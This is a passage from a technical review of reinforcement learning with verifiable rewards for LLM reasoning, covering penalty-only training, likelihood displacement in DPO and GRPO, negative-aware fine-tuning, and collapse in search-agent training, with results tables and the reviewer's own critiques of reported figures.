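Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. For PSR and NSR, they used the raw scores of +1 and −1 as advantages. They switched off the usual normalisation because it would have reduced every advantage to zero. For the evaluation, they sampled 256 attempts per problem.

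| Method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, NSR achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and lost nothing at pass@256. PSR also raised pass@1, but the share of problems it failed in all 256 attempts grew from 3.1% to 8.8%. PSR was already behind the base model at four attempts per problem. The AIME figures are much less certain, and NSR's lead over GRPO there at pass@256 is one problem.

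Entropy on the test problems followed the same order. It stayed close to the base model's level with NSR, fell quickly with PSR, and declined gradually with PPO and GRPO. With NSR, the model also got all eight attempts right on fewer training problems than with the other methods.

The comparison with GRPO is imperfect because the PPO and GRPO runs included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, and the PSR and NSR runs did not. PSR and NSR also concentrate on different problems. When a model solves a problem in all eight attempts, NSR does not train on it, while PSR still rewards all eight. Some of the damage from PSR may come from training on problems the model already solves every time, which GRPO avoids.

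A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering in its thinking mode but normally doesn't in its non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the non-thinking mode to see which methods would bring out an ability it was known to have. NSR reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9%, compared with 94.5% for the untrained model in thinking mode. PSR didn't improve the model and lowered its scores on MATH and AMC23, another competition. One explanation is that PSR reinforced the short answers the model already gave in this mode, whereas penalising the short answers that failed allowed longer reasoning.

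Weighted-REINFORCE is a compromise between the two parts. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and the weighted version reduces the reward for right attempts by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, right attempts score +0.1 and wrong ones −1. Apart from an overall scale factor, this is the ordinary policy gradient with a fixed baseline of $1/(1+\lambda) = 0.91$. On MATH, this method matched PPO's pass@1 and had the best or tied-for-best pass@$k$ at every $k$ up to 64.

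The small reward also made training more stable. After hundreds of updates, performance declined noticeably with pure NSR but not with Weighted-REINFORCE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that NSR could serve as a warm-up before standard training.

### Where penalties alone fall short

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Qwen models on mathematics, where their scores improve under almost any training signal. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B with correct rewards raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, from 40.8% to 71.0%. Random rewards raised it to 57.5%, and rewards for wrong answers to 57.0%. A large gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned specifically from its failures.

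The same paper compared NSR and PSR on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models it tested almost always failed. The full-signal baseline was DAPO.

| Model and test | Base | NSR | PSR | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
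| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

NSR worked about as well as PSR in mathematics but achieved nothing on the puzzles. Entropy stayed high on the puzzles too, so preserving variety doesn't help if hardly any of the attempts are right. The $p/(1-p)$ factor would predict this failure for a model with a pass rate near 1%. But the comparison may be slightly unfair to NSR. The experiment removed right attempts from the update but otherwise kept DAPO's settings, presumably including its normalisation, which gives wrong attempts on hard problems a much smaller penalty than −1.

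The evidence on Llama conflicts. In the final version of their paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Zhu and colleagues added experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The abstract lists it alongside the Qwen models and describes consistent gains over the base model at every $k$. But according to a third-party summary of the paper, every method made Llama worse, and NSR harmed it least. In *Mirage or Method?*, NSR improved the same model by 4.4 points on MATH500. The training recipes differ, so both results could be correct, but neither shows the large gains seen with Qwen.

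Several papers offer explanations. *AGPO* (2026) describes NSR as pruning wrong paths, which reveals the right one only if the model already gives it a reasonable probability. The paper concludes that pure NSR lacks the signal to establish correct reasoning in a weak model. *ResRL* (2026) points out that right and wrong attempts overlap, so suppressing a wrong attempt also suppresses sound content. *Learning from Mistakes* (Xueyun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise that wrong attempts contain sound content. It found that in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given solutions, adding wrong solutions improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. The paper attributes this partly to the valid steps in those solutions.

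Open-ended questions are harder for this method because an answer can be bad in far more ways than it can be good. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such questions and used a language model to judge the answers. PSR scored 0.783 and NSR only 0.544. NSR did better on two automatic measures, one based on word overlap with a reference answer, so its answers were relevant but apparently less precise. NSR also depends heavily on the verifier, because if the verifier rejects some right answers, the model is penalised for them and never rewarded.

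*Beyond Variance* (2026) provides weaker support for heavier penalties than it appears to. It gives right attempts a score of +1 and wrong ones $-\lambda_{\text{neg}}$, then normalises the scores within each group. Pass@k was lower with $\lambda_{\text{neg}} = 1$ than with larger values, and hardly changed above 50. But if the normalisation is GRPO's usual one, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation should cancel the weight entirely. In a group with two successes out of eight, wrong-answer scores of −1 and −100 both give advantages of +1.73 for right attempts and −0.58 for wrong ones. That would explain why pass@k hardly changed above 50, and would mean that the lower result at 1 came from noise or some other part of the set-up.

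### Does training add abilities or only bring them out?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that NSR refines what a model already knows and doesn't introduce new behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of RLVR in general. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that it is. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

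Three further findings support their view. On AIME 2024, a trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model could not. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every $k$. Yue and colleagues received a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS 2025.

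Lower diversity explains only part of the result. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, all had a pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which suggests that they are still far from bringing out all the abilities the base model already has.

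However, a model can become far more useful overall and still score lower on pass@k at large $k$. For a problem with pass rate $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a pass rate of 1% already gives a pass@256 of about 92%. If training raises the pass rate on one problem from 1% to 80% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 rises by only about 8 points on the first and falls by about 70 on the second.

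Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) base their explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* on this saturation. As a problem's pass rate $p$ rises, its pass@k improves at a rate of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 256$, the rate is 256 when $p$ is near zero, about 20 when $p$ is 1%, and almost zero when $p$ is 12.5%. They argue that most RLVR updates go to problems where pass@256 can no longer improve, and that these updates make the model's output less varied on all problems.

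They repeated Zhu and colleagues' set-up with standard RLVR. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult test sets rose above the base model's. Since every attempt at such a problem is wrong, this amounts to NSR on the hardest problems. The result is encouraging for penalties, but it doesn't show that the model learned new reasoning, because more varied output could also raise pass@256.

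In the standard run, Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes would appear without any training. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so sampling the base model again would make many such problems appear newly solvable or newly lost.

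Another reply is that pass@k counts base models' lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used a smaller reasoning model to grade each solution several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every $k$ up to 1,024.

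Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, attempts with sound reasoning have a positive advantage on average. The argument applies only to training problems, and flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer still gets a reward. In their training run, the model still used flawed reasoning in many of its answers to problems that it nearly always solved.

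Their measure is not conclusive. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model needed only a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The result also depends on a fallible judge, which might favour the more orderly solutions that training produces. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand. Among six of the hardest AIME 2024 problems that their base model solved, five had at least one solution with correct reasoning. This very small sample suggests that lucky guesses explain only part of the base models' success.

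Studies of what changes inside the models also give mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final output distribution but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. These findings are compatible because the first concerns only arithmetic errors. A feature could also have been present from the start without measurably contributing to reasoning.

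Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model's chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

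*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal result that training only on penalties for wrong answers makes no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model can in principle produce any answer, and in practice the limit depends on how many attempts can be sampled. If the model solves a problem once in 70,000 attempts, it can learn little from either rewards or penalties on that problem, so any improvement has to come from practice on easier problems or from information that the model's own attempts don't contain.

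## Contrasting right and wrong answers, and how this can harm the right ones

Most training methods combine rewards with penalties, so a single update pushes up the probability of right answers to a problem and pushes down the probability of wrong ones. This reliably widens the gap between the two, but both can become less likely as it widens. Researchers explained this effect in preference training in 2024, found a milder form in GRPO in 2025, and later that year blamed it for the collapse of models learning to use search engines.

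### Preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has preferred one response, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the loss for one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

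Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Training moves the parameters in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, so for a small step

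$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \propto \langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2$$

The gap grows in proportion to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and $g^-$ is sufficiently longer than $g^+$. For example, if $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, a step of size 1 changes the log-probability of the preferred response by about −0.6 and that of the other response by about −2.4.

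Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it using just one prompt and one-word answers. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In other cases, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as the same word without a capital letter.

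Their explanation depends on how a model computes its logits. Each logit is the inner product of a hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and a vector $w_v$ for the token $v$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$. The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the difference can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

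As a toy example, let the vectors be $(-1, 1)$ for "No", $(-1.5, -1)$ for "Never" and $(1, 1)$ for "Yes". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is $(0.5, 2)$, so a step of size one along this difference raises the logit of "No" by 1.5 and the logit of "Yes" by 2.5. If "No" starts at 85% and "Yes" at 10%, they end at 76% and 24%.

The same thing can happen with full-length responses. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They scored each training pair by the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. This score has the same form as the condition above, with hidden states in place of gradients. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly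 rewards the preferred response.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain that when training penalises a token, the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability, and the rest often lose it. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the penalised token was already unlikely.

It is also stronger when the model is more confident than in the earlier three-token example. Suppose the model gives 90% to token A, 8% to B and 2% to C, and B is the right continuation. With the same step size of one:

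| Update | A | B (right) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Penalise C | 95.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Penalise A | 88.4% | 9.4% | 2.2% |

Penalising the unlikely token C halves the probability of B, even though the update does not target B, whereas penalising A, the likely wrong token, raises it. DPO usually trains on a fixed collection of responses written by other models or by people, so many of its rejected responses are, like C, ones the model was already unlikely to produce. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is why long runs of DPO lower the probability of nearly every response they tracked, including the preferred ones. It could also explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after such training.

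As a partial safeguard, DPO multiplies each update by $1 - a$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ for the pair, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute less. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that process images and text, concludes that this factor often shrinks too little for "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability.

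### GRPO as a contrast between two groups

GRPO has no preference pairs, but with rewards of 0 and 1 it amounts to a contrast between the right and the wrong attempts in a group. Deng and colleagues prove that its objective for one problem reduces to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \sum_{i\ \text{right}} \min(\rho_i,\, 1+\varepsilon) \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \max(\rho_j,\, 1-\varepsilon)$$

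where $p$ is the fraction of the group that is right, $\rho$ is the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one, and $\varepsilon$ is the clipping limit. (The actual algorithm clips each token's ratio separately.) The two square roots are GRPO's usual advantages, and the update is again proportional to $g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}$.

The condition from DPO therefore applies here too. The right attempts in a group lose probability on average if $\langle g_{\text{right}}, g_{\text{wrong}} \rangle > \|g_{\text{right}}\|^2$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' norms, so this requires the wrong attempts to have the larger average gradient. They tend to if they are longer or contain more improbable tokens.

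GRPO has an advantage over DPO because it samples fresh attempts. Averaged over all the attempts a model could make, $g_{\text{wrong}}$ points exactly opposite to $g_{\text{right}}$, so penalising wrong attempts would always help the right ones. With only eight attempts, the two averages can point partly in the same direction, so displacement in GRPO is largely a small-sample problem.

### Learning from wrong answers through an implicit negative policy

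The same contrast also follows from supervised learning, in which a model only ever imitates examples. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, a paper from Tsinghua University, NVIDIA and two American universities, start from a simple identity. Let $\pi^+$ be the distribution of the old model's right attempts at a problem, $\pi^-$ the distribution of its wrong ones, and $r$ its pass rate. Then

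$$r\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-r)\,\pi^-(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

This holds because every attempt is either right or wrong. The goal is a new model $\pi_\theta$ that matches $\pi^+$. Imitating right attempts is one way to get there, and the identity provides another. Solving it for the wrong distribution, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^+$, gives an implicit negative policy:

$$\pi_\theta^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - r\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-r}$$

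Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is fixed, training this policy to imitate the wrong attempts lowers their probability under $\pi_\theta$. This requires no second network. Chen and colleagues prove that training on wrong attempts alone would recover $\pi^+$ exactly, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

In practice, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) samples a group of attempts, estimates $r$ from the share that are right, and skips groups that are all right or all wrong. It minimises $-\log \rho$ for each token of a right attempt and $-\log \frac{1 - r\rho}{1-r}$ for each token of a wrong one, where $\rho$ is again the ratio of new to old probability. At the start of an update, when $\rho = 1$, the slopes of the two logarithms are $1$ and $-r/(1-r)$. NFT also gives harder problems more weight. If this weight is $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$, the slopes multiplied by it equal GRPO's advantages.

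NFT and GRPO are the same algorithm when the data is on-policy. They differ only when a batch is used for several updates. GRPO then cuts off a token's gradient at the clipping limit, while NFT changes it gradually. NFT also shares GRPO's weaknesses. It learns nothing from a group in which every attempt failed, and it assigns the same blame to every token in a wrong attempt.

Chen and colleagues compared NFT with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the right attempts and discards the wrong ones. They averaged the scores over six mathematics tests.

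| Starting model | Before training | Right attempts only | NFT | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

Training on right attempts alone produced about 80% of the larger model's gain, and adding wrong ones produced the rest. The larger model gained more from its failures than the smaller one did (6.4 points compared with 3.4), and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that negative data matters more as models grow. But they compared only two models, and the smaller one was a mathematics specialist. Entropy fell during training on right attempts alone, but rose with both NFT and DAPO.

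### One update at a time

Displacement is hard to detect in an ordinary GRPO training run because each update mixes many problems, so Deng and colleagues tested each problem separately. They sampled eight attempts at each problem and kept only the problems with both right and wrong attempts. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update on that problem alone, measured the average change in the log-probability of its right attempts, and then reset the model to its original parameters.

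The likelihood of right answers fell on a substantial share of problems in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and barely rose on many problems in two Qwen models. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, since the likelihood should have clearly risen.

As a control, they repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero, so that only right attempts counted. The likelihood of the right attempts then rose far more, often several times as much on the problems where GRPO had raised it least. A small step along $g_{\text{right}}$ always makes the attempts it trains on more likely, so the control mainly shows how much of that increase the penalties cancel. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the likelihood of the right attempts at some problems rose more with penalties than without.

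The wrong attempts behind the weakest gains were nearly right, or right but with the answer in the wrong format. In one, about the graphs of quadratic functions, only the final step was wrong. In another, DeepSeek's model reached the correct answer of 770 several times but kept checking its work until it hit the length limit, so the attempt counted as a failure.

### How a penalty reaches the right answer

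Deng and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the last layer of the model. For that layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability is the outer product of two vectors: the prediction error $e_y - \pi$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and the hidden state $h$. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the product of two similarities. If $k$ is a token in a right attempt and $k'$ a token in a wrong one, penalising $k'$ lowers the log-probability of $k$ in proportion to

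$$\alpha_{k,k'} \, \langle h_k, h_{k'} \rangle, \qquad \alpha_{k,k'} = \langle e_{y_k} - \pi_k,\; e_{y_{k'}} - \pi_{k'} \rangle$$

The theorem adds these terms over all pairs of tokens from right and wrong attempts, weighted by GRPO's penalty, and subtracts the corresponding sum over pairs from right attempts, weighted by its reward. The larger the result, the less probability the right answer gains, and it may even lose some. If the model was in a similar internal state and made a similar choice in a right and a wrong attempt, penalizing the wrong attempt also penalizes the right one.

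The paper's example asks how many numbers below 30 are both prime and odd. Two attempts list the primes correctly, list the odd numbers, and look for the overlap. The right attempt lists the odd numbers up to 29 and gets the correct answer, nine. The wrong one stops at 27, so it misses the prime 29 and answers eight. Nearly everything else in the wrong attempt is sound, including words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". According to the theorem, these words are the most harmful to penalise.

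The sign of $\alpha$ shows why. Suppose that at one point in both attempts the model was choosing between two tokens at 50% each.

- If both attempts chose the same token, $\alpha$ is $+0.5$, and the penalty harms the right attempt.
- If they chose differently, as they did after 27, $\alpha$ is $-0.5$, and the penalty helps it.

Where the model gave one token a 99% probability and both attempts used it, $\alpha$ is only about 0.0002. So the harm comes mainly from sound steps where the probability was spread over several tokens, and the benefit comes mainly from the points where the attempts diverge.

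The proof treats each hidden state as independently adjustable in training, which ignores the layers that produce those states. It also assumes that all attempts begin with different tokens, but both attempts in the example begin with "To determine". The score still predicts displacement reasonably well. Among 57 problems for the DeepSeek model, 50% of the ten with the highest scores were also among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking.

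### Sparing the sound tokens

The remedy that Deng and colleagues propose, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens that would pull the right attempts down:

1. For each token in a wrong attempt, add up $\alpha_{k,k'}\langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle$ over all tokens $k$ of all the right attempts in the group.
2. Compute the same quantity for the tokens of each right attempt, average it over the attempt, and take the smallest of these averages as a threshold.
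3. In the wrong attempts, select the tokens that score above the threshold.
4. Multiply the advantage of the selected tokens by $2|0.5 - p|$, and leave the others unchanged.

The selected tokens keep half their penalty when two of eight attempts are right, and none of it when four are. The calculation reuses hidden states that GRPO already computes, and it took about 4% of the training time for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

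NTHR assigns credit by reducing the penalty on text in a failed attempt that resembles text in the right attempts. It doesn't look for the mistake itself, so the remaining text keeps the full penalty whether or not it is wrong. NTHR also needs at least one right attempt, so it can't help with a group where every attempt failed.

In the single-update test, NTHR raised the gains of right attempts on every problem, while sparing the same number of random tokens helped only slightly. The effect on accuracy is much less clear. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

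| Model | GRPO | Positive-only | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | – | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | – | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | – | 36.3 |

Each model answered each question once, and the AMC test is almost as small as AIME, so one AMC problem is worth 2.5 points. The 0.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes mostly from one more correct answer on AIME. The 2.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-3B comes from one more correct answer on AIME and five more on AMC, while its scores on the larger MATH500 and OlympiadBench tests fell by 1.0 and 3.1 points.

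Changing the details of the method also affects the result as much as using it in place of plain GRPO. With two other rules for scaling the penalty in step 4, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 40.6, which is below plain GRPO, and 42.7, compared with 41.9 for NTHR. NTHR averaged higher than plain GRPO on every model tested, which is mildly encouraging, but these were small single runs, so the difference could still be noise.

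### Collapse in search agents

Displacement seems to do more damage when a model uses a tool over several turns. Some of the same researchers studied this in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions by querying a search engine over Wikipedia. With ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards fell to zero.

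Before the collapse, rewards rose at first while the probability of right attempts stayed flat. In the run described in most detail, that probability then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120. Rewards were still rising during this decline, so anyone watching only the reward would have noticed the problem late. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the model began to produce nonsense.

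They argue that the decline reinforces itself. As displacement lowers the probability of everything the model writes, its wrong attempts contain more improbable tokens, and penalties push hardest on those. The larger pushes further lower the probability of similar right attempts. The upward push from rewards on right attempts grows in the same way, but from about step 80 the wrong attempts were consistently less likely than the right ones. By steps 120 to 140, a single update lowered the probability of the right attempts on more than half of the problems tested.

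Search agents are especially prone to this for two reasons. First, text from a search engine is unlike what the model would write, and each further round of search made the model's next words less probable. Second, right and wrong attempts tend to start the same way. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of the wrong attempts retrieved the same documents as the first query in a right attempt. GRPO penalised those good queries along with the bad answers, and their probability fell faster than that of the second turn. In one pair of attempts, both attempts' searches found the winner of a 2015 Australian rugby league final, but the attempt that answered "North Queensland Cowboys" passed while the one that answered "North Queensland" failed.

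The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a term to the loss that resists falls in probability. For each token, let $\Delta_k$ be the old log-probability minus the new one, so that a positive value means a fall. For each turn of an attempt, the added loss is

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

averaged over the number of tokens and multiplied by 0.2. It applies only if the turn as a whole has become less likely, and then only to the tokens that fell. A variant puts less weight on the final answer, to encourage the model to search more than once. These are the average percentages of exactly matching answers on seven question sets:

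| Starting model | GRPO | With LLDS | With LLDS, less weight on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 | – |

The paper reports the improvement from 31.2 to 44.0 as 45.2%, but it is 41%. The 45.2% figure matches a baseline of 30.3 from training on fewer kinds of question. More than half of the improvement came from the variant that encourages more searches, which has little to do with displacement. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse, so part of the gain comes from being able to train for longer. PPO is more stable in this setting, so it is probably a fairer comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B, PPO scored 43.1, which is 4.9 points below LLDS.

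The evidence that LLDS prevents the collapse is strong. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at around step 200. An LLDS weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable through step 500. The evidence that displacement was the root cause is weaker, because LLDS resists any fall in probability, whatever the cause. Other researchers have blamed the mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, and LLDS might well suppress that problem too. LLDS also protects every attempt whose advantage is zero, including the wrong attempts in groups where every attempt failed.

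### Why training on penalties alone can still work

Zhu and colleagues trained only on penalties and nearly matched GRPO, which is surprising if penalties make right answers less likely. Part of the explanation is that displacement concerns only the probability of the particular right attempts in a group, and a problem usually has many other right solutions. A model can become less likely to repeat one of those attempts word for word and still be right more often. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on many problems the positive-only control raised the probability of sampled right attempts the most, but its accuracy was 1.3 points below GRPO's.

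The source of the wrong answers also matters. Zhu and colleagues penalised the model's own recent attempts, which consist largely of tokens to which it assigns high probability, like token A in the table above. Displacement was worst when the rejected responses came from elsewhere, or when the wrong attempts had become improbable late in a failing run.

Penalties may also play a different role when they are the only signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether rewards or penalties pushed a model towards the responses it gave once training had finished. They measured this at each checkpoint by taking the inner product of two gradients. When they trained Llama models to forget certain facts using penalties alone, the penalties pushed steadily towards the final responses, although they specified only what to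 avoid. In PPO and GRPO, the rewards pushed towards the final responses and the penalties pushed away, and the two roughly cancelled.

Wang and colleagues suggest that penalties in GRPO keep the model exploring alternatives, which fits the higher entropy that NFT and penalty-only training preserve. But lazy displacement over a whole run would look like the same cancellation. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that pushing the model away from the final responses doesn't show that the alternatives are better.

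Displacement might also explain why performance eventually declined in Zhu and colleagues' experiments when training only penalized wrong attempts, but not when it also gave right attempts a small reward. Without that reward, small losses in the probability of right answers could accumulate, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

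## Which failures to penalise, and how strongly

A penalty makes a wrong attempt less likely, but it doesn't specify what should become more likely instead. The softmax passes most of the freed probability to the model's next most likely option, which may be another mistake. When a group includes right attempts, their rewards show what to make more likely, but a group of only failures has no such rewards. *BaNEL* (Lee, Amos and Fanti, 2025) reports that long training on penalties alone eventually destroys what the model learned in pre-training.

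The verifier also gives every failure in such a group the same mark, so a rule that penalises some failures more than others needs other information. Researchers have tried using the model's confidence, the results of the other attempts, partial credit, and how closely a wrong answer resembles a right one.

### Heavier penalties for confident mistakes

LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), the method that Feng and colleagues propose, penalises a wrong answer more heavily if the model was confident in it. The derivation treats the model as a predictor of correctness. Suppose a problem has $n$ right answers and an ideal model spreads its probability evenly over them. Each right answer then has probability $D = 1/n$ and each wrong one has probability 0, so dividing by $D$ gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For a model still in training, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/D$ can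 serve as its estimate of the chance that $y$ is right. The standard way to fit such an estimate is to maximise the log-likelihood of the observed marks $r$:

$$r \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{D} + (1-r) \log\left(1 - \frac{\pi_\theta}{D}\right)$$

The gradient of this expression is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, multiplied by a weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\dfrac{\pi_\theta}{D - \pi_\theta} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

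Right answers therefore count as they do in the plain policy gradient. The penalty on a wrong answer equals the odds the model assigns to that answer being right. For example, if two of six options in a multiple-choice question are right, $D$ is 0.5. A wrong option with a probability of 30% then gets a penalty of $0.3/(0.5 - 0.3) = 1.5$, and one with a probability of 5% gets $0.05/(0.5 - 0.05) \approx 0.11$.

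The practical version departs quite far from this. The probability of a long attempt is minuscule and depends mainly on its length, so the formula would penalise one attempt in a group and ignore the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\bar\pi$. They also can't calculate $D$ when no attempt is right, so in an all-failed group they set it to twice the largest $\bar\pi$. Each wrong answer then scores

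$$-\frac{1}{G} \cdot \frac{\bar\pi}{D - \bar\pi}$$

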